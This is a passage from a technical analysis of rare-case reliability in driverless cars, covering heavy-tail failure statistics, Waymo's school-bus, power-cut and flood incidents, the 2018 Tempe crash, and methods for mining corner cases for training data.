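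A cluster of failures can overwhelm a safeguard that works well on ordinary days. Many driverless services use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a vehicle information or advice. Suppose a service has 20 assistants and each request takes one of them two minutes. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 1,000 vehicles ask for help at once, the last vehicle gets its answer after 100 minutes. Koopman wants companies to plan their staffing for such surges.

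### Repairs that fail and places that are new

Engineers may also need to see a failure several times before they understand it. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if each fault must cause d failures before engineers repair it, the limit rises to Nd/(eT), so a team that needs five failures per fault may have to test five times as long for the same guarantee.

Repairs that introduce new faults seem to be a smaller concern. Further use exposes a new fault just as it exposed the old one, so the long-run limit hardly changes. In an experiment with three versions of a program that contained 31 distinct faults in total, most of the measured times to failure were longer than the limit required. Only one fell far short, because of a fault that a repair had introduced, and that fault had little effect on later progress.

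This reassurance applies less well to neural networks. A programmer can often change one branch of a conventional program without affecting the rest, but retraining a network may change its response to every scene. One round of retraining could introduce many new defects, and Koopman's example of Waymo and school buses suggests that it may also fail to fix the original one.

Moving to a new area can also undo earlier progress. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that software has no operating history in a new mode of use, so its failure rate can jump when it enters one. They saw signs of this in Tropico-R, a Brazilian-designed telephone exchange system that became less reliable after long use, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites with different call patterns. A robotaxi company that expands to another city takes the same risk. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*,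 adds that both software updates and changes in the surroundings may invalidate earlier driving experience.

### When one repair cures many failures

So far each repair has removed one kind of surprise, but a single defect can cause many. Bishop and Bloomfield define a fault by the region of inputs that activates it. The perception system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing might miss a child in a raincoat, a road worker in a vest and a cyclist in a racing jersey. These could be recorded in an incident log as three kinds of surprise, but better training data might fix them all.

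Suppose the 100,000 kinds in Koopman's example fall into families of equal size, and fixing one kind also fixes all the others in its family. The table shows how this would change the results of the same billion-mile test.

| Kinds cured by each repair | Number of families | Miles between surprises after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.11 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 million |
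| 1,000 | 100 | 22 billion |

With families of 1,000, the vehicle does exactly as well as the one with only 100 kinds of surprise, but with families of ten, the repairs still achieve little. The heavy-tail argument therefore depends on the number of separate defects, which may be far smaller than the number of strange situations on the road. In his summary of the argument, Koopman recommends using observed data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations.

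It is unclear how many related failures a typical repair fixes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists the effectiveness of debugging among the open questions for automated vehicles.

A learned model may also handle new situations without any repair, because something it has already learned applies to them. This can't happen in Novikov's model, where each situation is either mastered or not and mastering one doesn't help with another. Novikov names generalisation and the transfer of skills as limitations of the approach.

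*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses a learner that can generalise. It learns rules for how parts combine, and each input uses several rules. The learner classifies an input correctly only if it has learned all of them, so its error is

error = 1 − g^m

where m is the number of rules an input uses and g is the probability that any one of them is a rule the learner knows. If m is 8, the error is 7.7 percent when g is 99 percent and 0.8 percent when g is 99.9 percent.

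Learning rules helps greatly, because a thousand rules used eight at a time allow 10²⁴ sequences, too many for any learner to see. But if the rules' frequencies follow a power law, some rules will be too rare to learn from the available data. The exponent at which the error falls is then still 1 − 1/α, except that α now describes the rules. Generalisation therefore makes the error much lower at the start, but the error falls faster afterwards only if the rules have a lighter tail than the situations did.

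### Whether the power law continues

The shape of the tail was an assumption, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the heading of a 2018 slide. Measurements of conventional software suggest another possibility.

*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports that a log-normal distribution fitted failure data from IBM software better than a power law did. Under a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the failure rates form a bell curve, so faults eventually become scarce as their failure rates fall. This pattern is plausible because a program reaches a given line of code only after a series of decisions. The chance of reaching that line is the product of many varying probabilities, and such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution. The frequency of an unusual road scene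 is also a product of several probabilities, so it might follow the same pattern, although evidence from program code can't establish that.

The width of the bell curve, σ, was between 2.6 and 3.5 for several large IBM and Stratus systems. The next table shows the share of the original failure rate that remains under a log-normal distribution with σ = 3 and a power law with α = 2, both scaled to leave the same share after a million miles.

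| Miles driven, with perfect repairs | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 43% | 43% |
| 100 million | 4% | 5% |
| 10 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 0.04% | 0.0003% |

At 100 million miles, a power law and a log-normal are too close to tell apart in noisy field data, but by a trillion miles they differ by a factor of more than 100. A developer who extrapolates from early results could therefore be far too pessimistic with a power law or far too optimistic with a log-normal.

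A vehicle can also be safe enough before its developers have caught every edge case. Koopman wrote in 2026 that the question was always whether developers could catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that point is easily a decade away, if they can reach it at all.

### What field data can show

Disengagement reports are the obvious source of data on the distribution of rare failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported from Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019.

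| Company | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Estimated change in rate per month | Distinguishable from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,000 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 8,300 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 4,400 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,700 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the lowest rate and no clear improvement, which fits a company that had fixed its common defects and reached a heavy tail. But its results are also consistent with any yearly change from a fall of nearly half to a rise of 13 percent, and it may have moved its cars to harder routes. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, as would be expected from the early repair of common defects under almost any distribution.

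The monthly counts also varied more than they would if the events were independent. Their variance was about twice the expected value for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Clustered failures could explain this, and so could changes in the fleets or their routes.

None of this evidence determines α. The analysis doesn't sort disengagements by cause or track individual repairs. Not every disengagement is dangerous, and some dangerous behaviour isn't counted because nobody takes over. Incident reports describe causes in more detail, but Pan and colleagues note that the reports usually omit the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a rate. They call for a shared record that links each failure to the exposure, software version and operating conditions.

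*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a power law in the random variation of how people and automated systems drive. This helps simulate rare manoeuvres, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of defect a vehicle has. The error of large neural networks also falls as a power of the amount of training data, but Novikov shows that three different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so the curve alone can't identify the distribution of situations behind it.

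Developers could estimate the remaining risk from their own records without knowing α. The Good–Turing estimate works for failures too, with miles in place of examples:

R(T) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / T

In Koopman's billion-mile test, the vehicle with 100,000 kinds would have about 990 that occurred exactly once, which gives a remaining rate of 0.99 per million miles. The vehicle with 100 kinds would probably have none.

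To use the estimate, a company has to keep counting a situation even after it has fixed the vehicle to handle it correctly. As with the road objects, the result also depends on how the company sorts the cases. The raincoat, the vest and the racing jersey add three to the count of kinds seen only once if the company treats them as separate kinds, but add nothing if it treats them as a single defect seen three times.

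## Incidents in deployed vehicles

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and some still did so after the company updated its software. School buses are common in American cities, so the case is a good test of how far rarity explains failures on public roads.

### School buses in Austin

A school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on.

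The first incident that federal investigators took up happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had very likely happened already.

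Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users would move. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Engineers found the problem in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

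By this account, the cars detected the buses and at least began to stop for them. The danger arose when an update to one part of the system changed how the cars balanced two reasonable aims, staying stopped and keeping out of the way. This altered their response to a scene they had apparently handled before.

The defect described in the recall may not explain every incident, because some may have happened before the August software release. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* counts incidents from the first week of classes in August, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports nine in Atlanta since May, though these may only be the dates when counting began. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, finds the behaviour worrying whether it was old or new. If it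 was old, Waymo either didn't know about it or didn't act. If it was new, the company's earlier safe miles came from different software and were not a reliable guide to how the new version would behave.

In November the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Its letter, which Government Technology quotes, described a car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's count of 19 incidents in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

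The district told NHTSA that five of the incidents happened in November, after a software update. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because installation was not finished until 17 November and Waymo says the last citation it links to the defect was from 14 November.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Every vehicle had received the new software more than three weeks earlier, and the filing added a legal record but no further repair. Koopman counts two failed fixes, but the filing describes only one remedy. He may be counting the update and the recall separately, or including an earlier update.

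FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the school district in December to review what it called "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate in February that this work was under way, according to Medill on the Hill (2026).

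The data collection suggests that Waymo also suspected its perception system couldn't always tell whether a bus's signals were on, a weakness the recall filing doesn't mention. Recordings of flashing lights would help with that problem but would do little to correct a rule about blocking other vehicles.

### The incident of 12 January

The best-documented incident supports that suspicion. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in a preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

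At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights on and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

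The vehicle had stopped correctly and its software had sent the right query, but the assistant's wrong answer removed the safeguard. This is the danger, noted earlier, of relying on a person to check a learned function. The notice omits what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and whether the four passing cars influenced the reply.

These facts are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the inquiry is expected to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, which puts the conclusions in early 2027.

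On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Opening a query doesn't establish that the remedy was inadequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator says most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

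### Counting the violations

News reports give totals of 12, 19, 20, 22, 23 and 24 incidents. The totals differ mostly because the reports have different dates. The count below starts with the district's 19 incidents and adds the later ones with known dates.

| Date | Running total for Austin |
|---|---|
| By 24 November 2025 | 19 |
| 11 December | 20 |
| 13 December | 21 |
| 19 December | 22 |
| 12 January 2026 | 23 |
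| 14 January | 24 |

This agrees with The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026), which counted 22 incidents through 19 December and noted that children were visible in seven of the videos. It also agrees with Blad's figure of 23 and FOX 7 Austin's figure of 24, if FOX 7's count includes 14 January. Waymo's figure of 12 instead counts the citations the company linked to the recalled defect.

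NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix doesn't fit these totals, because only five of the 24 did. The regulator must be using a larger or different set, perhaps with incidents from later months and other cities, so the public count for Austin is an incomplete measure of the problem. Austin also has unusually good surveillance, with cameras on every school bus in the district to record passing cars, while Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. A city may therefore have no reported violations because nobody is recording them.

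The Austin figures are also too small to show how well the fix worked. If all 19 early incidents fell between 20 August and 17 November, they averaged about 1.5 a week. The next five averaged about 0.6 a week over eight weeks. Those weeks included school holidays, when few buses run, and with only five incidents, chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

Comparisons with human drivers have a similar problem. Austin police had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers for passing school buses, so Waymo's share was tiny. An assistant chief of the district's police replied that about 98 percent of people who received one citation in the autumn term didn't receive a second. Waymo's record isn't directly comparable, because one person may meet a stopped bus a few times a month while Waymo's whole fleet counts as a single driver. The comparison is still relevant to how quickly mistakes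 are corrected, since a cited person can correct the mistake at once, whereas Waymo's cars kept making it for months.

A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped school bus. If Waymo's Austin cars did so 200 times a week over the 13 weeks to mid-November, the 19 violations would be a failure rate of about 1 in 140. With 2,000 encounters a week, the rate would be about 1 in 1,400. Peña has said that the national fleet handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that he is confident it does better than people. Koopman roughly estimates that it does perhaps ten times worse. Neither claim includes the Austin encounter counts needed to test it.

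### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test car. A safety operator was behind the wheel.

The NTSB's 2019 final report found that Uber's automated driving system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. The system was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When it finally recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless hard stops. Uber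 had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The operator was looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

People rarely push bicycles across roads at night, and the changing labels suggest that the perception system handled this case poorly. But people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and under ISO 21448, leaving them out of the design was an insufficiency of specification. More training images of people with bicycles might have made the labels more consistent without changing the one-second delay, the disabled brakes or the operator's distraction.

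### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic, and describes a citywide power cut as an event the cars had not been trained for.

Waymo, by contrast, said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. With so many lights out at once, the company said, these requests formed a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers.

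If that is right, the cars could handle a single dark traffic light, and the rare part was how many were dark at once. A car tested at one dark junction would have passed. Koopman makes the same point to Yoshida with an example of 1,000 vehicles. If 98 percent of them handle the situation correctly, 20 are still in trouble. If the cars failed independently at that rate, the number in trouble would almost never exceed 50, so hundreds of stalled cars point to a shared cause, such as the queue for assistance or the common software.

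He recommends a full rehearsal in the city, like the emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal can uncover a wrong assumption that no driving dataset contains, such as how many people will be on duty to answer calls. A power cut of this size is rare on any given day, but earthquakes are expected in San Francisco, and one could cut power and block roads at the same time.

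### Floodwater in Texas

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. Floodwater from Salado Creek carried it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The system detected the water but responded to it wrongly. On faster roads, the software could slow after such a detection without stopping. The small road-surface classifier in the earlier example failed differently, because it had seen too few floods and mistook deep water for a wet road.

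The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Waymo had no final software remedy when NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the recall on 11 May.

The danger was foreseeable. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in force around San Antonio that day, so a dispatcher with a weather feed could have kept the car away. On 4 April, according to WPXI, another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water in the same city. The chronology in the recall filing begins on 20 April and omits this earlier incident. The street involved may not have counted as a higher-speed road, but the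 incident had already shown that a car could drive into deep water.

### Rare in the world or rare in the data

None of the four cases resulted from an unforeseeable situation. The table gives the most plausible interpretation of each. Waymo and Uber haven't published their training data, so the middle column is largely inference.

| Case | Rare in the world? | Rare in the data? | Other failures |
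|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, Austin | No | Possibly, for some patterns of lights | A software update that changed priorities; a remote assistant's wrong answer; a decision to keep driving at school times |
| Tempe | Crossing outside a crosswalk is common; doing so at night with a bicycle is less so | Possibly | No provision for such pedestrians; delayed and disabled braking; a distracted operator |
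| Power cut, San Francisco | A dark light is not; a citywide cut is | Probably, at that scale | Too little capacity to answer requests; the same behaviour in every car |
| Floodwater, San Antonio | Uncommon, but forecast that day | Unclear, since the car detected the water | A rule that allowed slowing without stopping; weather limits that were too loose |

More training examples of similar scenes might have helped in Austin and Tempe, where perception was apparently uncertain. They would have done little to reduce the backlog in San Francisco or change the response to the water in San Antonio.

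### The dispute over the term "edge case"

Calling an event an edge case suggests that developers could hardly have foreseen it. Koopman's complaint that companies use the term as an excuse applies most clearly to situations that every learner driver studies. Tech Brew notes that many robotaxi incidents, including those with school buses, aren't edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Waymo's two recall filings describe the problems with school buses and floodwater as defects and don't use the term "edge case".

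*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 recalls of all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Austin police had raised the problem with hand signals by January. Police hand signals may well be rare in driving data, as stop signs held by road workers are, but a developer can know that police direct traffic without seeing it in the data.

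Ed Olson, who runs the driverless vehicle company May Mobility, argues against trying to collect every edge case. He told Tech Brew that this approach fails because "you're always encountering new situations", such as a person carrying a disco ball down the street. He thinks vehicles need to reason about unfamiliar scenes, as a newly qualified 16-year-old driver can. This fits the heavy tail described earlier, and it would be unreasonable to blame a company for leaving disco balls out of its training data. But his argument is about situations that nobody has listed, so it doesn't apply to school buses, which driving tests have long covered.

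A stopped school bus in Austin on a school morning isn't an edge case under BSI's definition, because it isn't rare. It may be one under Koopman's 2026 definition, if the data held too few examples of the bus's lights. Someone using Koopman's definition can therefore call the incidents edge cases and still hold the developer responsible. Calling an incident an edge case doesn't show that it was unforeseeable. A company claiming that would have to show that a competent engineer reviewing the operational design domain in advance would have missed the situation.

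Koopman also asks whether a fleet should keep operating once cameras have documented that it is breaking a safety rule, whatever label the failure is given. Waymo could have stopped driving at school times, put safety drivers in the cars or routed them away from buses. Any of these would have reduced the risk while engineers worked on the cause, though it would also have limited service.

### What crash averages can show

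Operators answer such criticism with their overall record. Waymo began its reply to one report of a violation by claiming that its cars have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers, according to Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gives a later figure of 13 times, based on the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles. Waymo also claims a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026). None of these reports gives a confidence interval.

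A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. It compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road. In collisions between vehicles at junctions, the driverless cars had 96 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag opened (76 to 98 percent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

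Even the low ends of these intervals are large improvements, but the "times fewer" figures are imprecise. The same data are compatible with an 87 percent reduction, which means about 8 times fewer crashes, and a 99 percent reduction, which means 100 times fewer.

This is good evidence that the cars avoid many common crashes, and it matters for the overall balance of harm. A reader of Koopman's post asked whether we should accept vehicles that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. They would be hard to refuse if the only alternative were having none. But a company can usually keep the general benefit and restrict its cars in those situations, as Waymo did with floods.

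The average also can't show whether those bad situations exist. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 pedestrian injuries over some distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet causes 10 injuries beside stopped school buses, ten times the human number, and about 100 elsewhere, a tenth of the human number. Its total of 110 is 89 percent lower than the human total. Waymo's claim about pedestrians and Koopman's rough estimate about school buses could therefore both be right.

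The Austin incidents don't count in the comparison because none ended in a collision. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, when the recalled software was in wide use. The defect could have killed a child even though it did not affect the crash rate over that distance.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and estimated from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If those figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy, since impact energy rises with the square of speed. The comparison doesn't show whether 17 miles per hour was a sensible speed there, with other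 children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at that time of day.

The distances driven are still short for estimating death rates. By the 3/N rule, 170 million miles without a death would support an upper limit of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the American average of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet with that average death rate would have about a 16 percent chance of driving that far without a death. Neither calculation accounts for clusters of failures, which an earthquake or flood might cause.

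## Finding rare cases and adding them to the training data

When a vehicle mishandles a rare scene, engineers usually look for more examples of it and retrain the model. Many companies also search their recordings for such scenes before anything goes wrong. The work forms a loop:

1. Vehicles record sensor data as they drive.
2. Software and people select the clips worth keeping.
3. Annotators label the clips.
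4. Engineers retrain the model on the old data and the new clips.
5. They test it on rare scenes that it hasn't trained on, and on ordinary scenes to check that it hasn't become worse at those.

The second step is difficult because ordinary scenes far outnumber rare ones. Suppose one mile in 3,000 is unusual, as in Waymo's search of its driving logs, and software flags 95 percent of the unusual miles and 1 percent of the ordinary ones. In 3 million miles, it flags 950 unusual miles and about 30,000 ordinary ones, so reviewers have to discard about 32 miles for each one they keep.

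A good description of a case that has already been found helps in finding or making more. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) proposed a format for these descriptions that software could read. One example describes a winter scene with the sun low over the road, poor visibility, an approaching car and a pedestrian crossing from the left. A fleet could use this description as a trigger for recording, a test team could use it as a script, and a simulator could generate variations of it. The paper proposed a research agenda and left open how to find the first example of a case.

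### Scoring video by how hard it is to predict

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method for finding corner cases, which it defines as unpredictable, relevant objects in relevant places. Bolte and colleagues reasoned that an automated vehicle can cope with what it can predict. Their software uses this definition to score each video frame in five steps.

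1. A neural network looks at the preceding frames and predicts the next one.
2. The software subtracts the real frame from the prediction, which gives an error for every pixel.
3. A second network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes. The software keeps the errors for people, riders and six kinds of vehicle, and sets all others to zero.
4. It squares each remaining error and multiplies it by a weight, which falls from 1 in the bottom row of the image to 0 in the top row. Objects lower in the image are usually closer to the car.
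5. It adds up the results and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

Before rescaling, the score is

Σ e² · (1 − h / (H − 1))

where e is a pixel's error, h is its row counted upwards from 0, and H is the number of rows.

Suppose the image has 256 rows. A pedestrian who has just stepped into the road covers 400 pixels around row 51, where the weight is 0.8. If the average squared error there is 900, the pedestrian adds 400 × 900 × 0.8 = 288,000. An oncoming car covers 1,000 pixels around row 102, where the weight is 0.6. It moves more predictably, so its average squared error is only 100, and it adds 1,000 × 100 × 0.6 = 60,000, for a total of 348,000. If the frame totals across the whole video range from 20,000 to 500,000, this frame's score is (348,000 − 20,000) / (500,000 − 20,000), or about 0.68.

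In a demonstration video from Stuttgart, the score was highest for a woman who suddenly crossed the street at a bend. This result is encouraging, but Bolte and colleagues knew of no driving video with labelled corner cases, so they couldn't count how many the score missed.

Judging from the formula, the score would miss some corner cases. A mattress in the lane adds nothing because it belongs to none of the eight classes. A kneeling person also adds nothing if the second network mistakes them for road surface, so the score misses the mistake that engineers most need to find. Even when labeled correctly, a person who kneels without moving is easy to predict from one frame to the next. Scores from separately rescaled videos also aren't comparable, because rescaling gives the highest-scoring frame a 1 even in an uneventful video.

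### Measuring distance from the training data

A later approach is based on how closely a new image resembles the training images. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an input whose probability under the training distribution is close to zero. This resembles Koopman's 2026 definition of an edge case. Schmidt and colleagues object to older lists of corner cases that include traffic jams, because the level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler work only in traffic jams.

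The framework has one branch for semantic corner cases and another for covariate ones. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar setting, such as a bear in a street. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as it does in snow.

In the semantic branch, a network estimates the evidence for each known class at each pixel. A pixel's uncertainty is the number of classes divided by its total evidence. With 19 classes, a total of 190 gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and a total of 19, the minimum, gives 1. A cluster of very uncertain pixels may be an unknown object. Schmidt and colleagues illustrate this branch with examples of a bear and a frisbee and rely on earlier work for measurements.

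For the covariate branch, the network condenses the whole new image into a list of numbers. The software then estimates how common similar lists are among the training images, either by measuring the distance to the 50th nearest one or by fitting a density to all of them. It flags the image if similar lists are rare.

To test this branch, they trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather, and mixed in images from elsewhere. The table gives the AUC for ranking the new images as more unusual than Cityscapes images. The last column gives results for a simpler method that averages the network's uncertainty over all pixels.

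| New images | Fitted density | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.998 | 0.095 |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 0.999 | 0.370 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.999 | 0.295 |
| Cityscapes with rain | 0.991 | 0.446 |
| Cityscapes with fog | 0.845 | 0.502 |

The simpler method mostly did worse than chance, so the network tended to assign higher confidence to images of Indian roads than to images of the streets it had trained on. A finder that selects low-confidence images would have picked the wrong ones.

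The high figures for the fitted density should be read with some caution, because the software had to tell one dataset from another, and datasets differ in their cameras as well as their scenes. Picking out one strange clip is harder when the whole fleet uses the same camera.

Fog is the weak point, with an AUC of 0.985 for the thickest fog but only 0.678 for the thinnest. Schmidt and colleagues argue that missing thin fog matters less because it hardly affects the model, but one of their own results suggests otherwise. They added fog to images of small obstacles on roads and measured the share of ordinary pixels that a network wrongly flags when set to catch 95 percent of the obstacle pixels. For one network, that share rose from 26 percent in clear air to 45 percent in the thinnest fog, while a second network performed just as well in the fog as in clear air.

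### Mining fleet recordings

Fleet recordings supply real scenes with real sensor noise and human behaviour. Xu and colleagues built Waymo's public long-tail dataset from such recordings, sorting candidates into 11 categories, most with written criteria. The cyclist category covers groups of riders and riders who lose control nearby, and the debris category covers large boxes, glass, metal, animals and flooded roads. For one category, they used Gemini to search the database for particular rare objects. Other long-tail datasets use different rules. For example, nuReasoning includes only scenes in which something unusual changed the vehicle's behaviour.

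The finished set has 4,021 clips, of which 2,037 are for training. For the validation clips, annotators find the moment when the critical event first becomes visible. They then choose three paths the car could take over the next five seconds and rate each out of 10. They deduct two points for a safety violation, a legal violation or a late reaction, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. A model scores well if its planned path stays close to a highly rated one.

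In Waymo's own test, training on the new clips raised the score on rare scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving the model more cameras raised it by another 0.08. Xu and colleagues report no margin of error for these small gains and no corresponding result for ordinary driving.

Mining can't supply a scene the fleet hasn't recorded. *M4World* (2026), which describes a system that generates driving video, reports a shortage of examples of a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the entire vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving yielded fewer than five clips.

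### Staging scenes

Engineers can stage a scene if they know which one they want. A test team can place a kneeling dummy on a closed track and film it from many angles, at dusk and in rain, with the correct label known in advance. Waymo may have used this approach in its work on school bus lights in Austin. Staged recordings don't show how often a scene occurs, and a team can stage only what it has thought of.

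People can also find rare cases by provoking them in a simulator, since doing so on real roads would be dangerous. In *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022), two drivers shared one simulated car. The first saw only the output of a neural network, a picture in which each class of object has its own colour. The second saw the normal view and took over when the first was about to do something dangerous. Each takeover suggested that the network had missed something important, so the computer saved the three seconds before it.

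Kowol and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained network, which led to a takeover every 3.3 kilometres on average. They selected 50 cases involving pedestrians (1,500 images) and used them to replace 1,500 of the 5,100 original training images. The new images contained more pedestrians, so the researchers also made a third training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. The table shows how well fully trained networks outlined pedestrians, measured as the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area.

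| Training images | 21 new critical scenes | 21 ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% |

About three-quarters of the gain in critical scenes came from training the network on more pedestrians. The corner cases raised the score there by another 2.8 points but lowered it by 2.1 points in ordinary scenes. In a second round of driving, takeovers happened once every 9.3 kilometres with the original mix, every 7.8 with more pedestrians and every 13.9 with the corner cases. The corner-case figure is based on only 11 takeovers, so chance could explain the improvement.

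### Generating scenes

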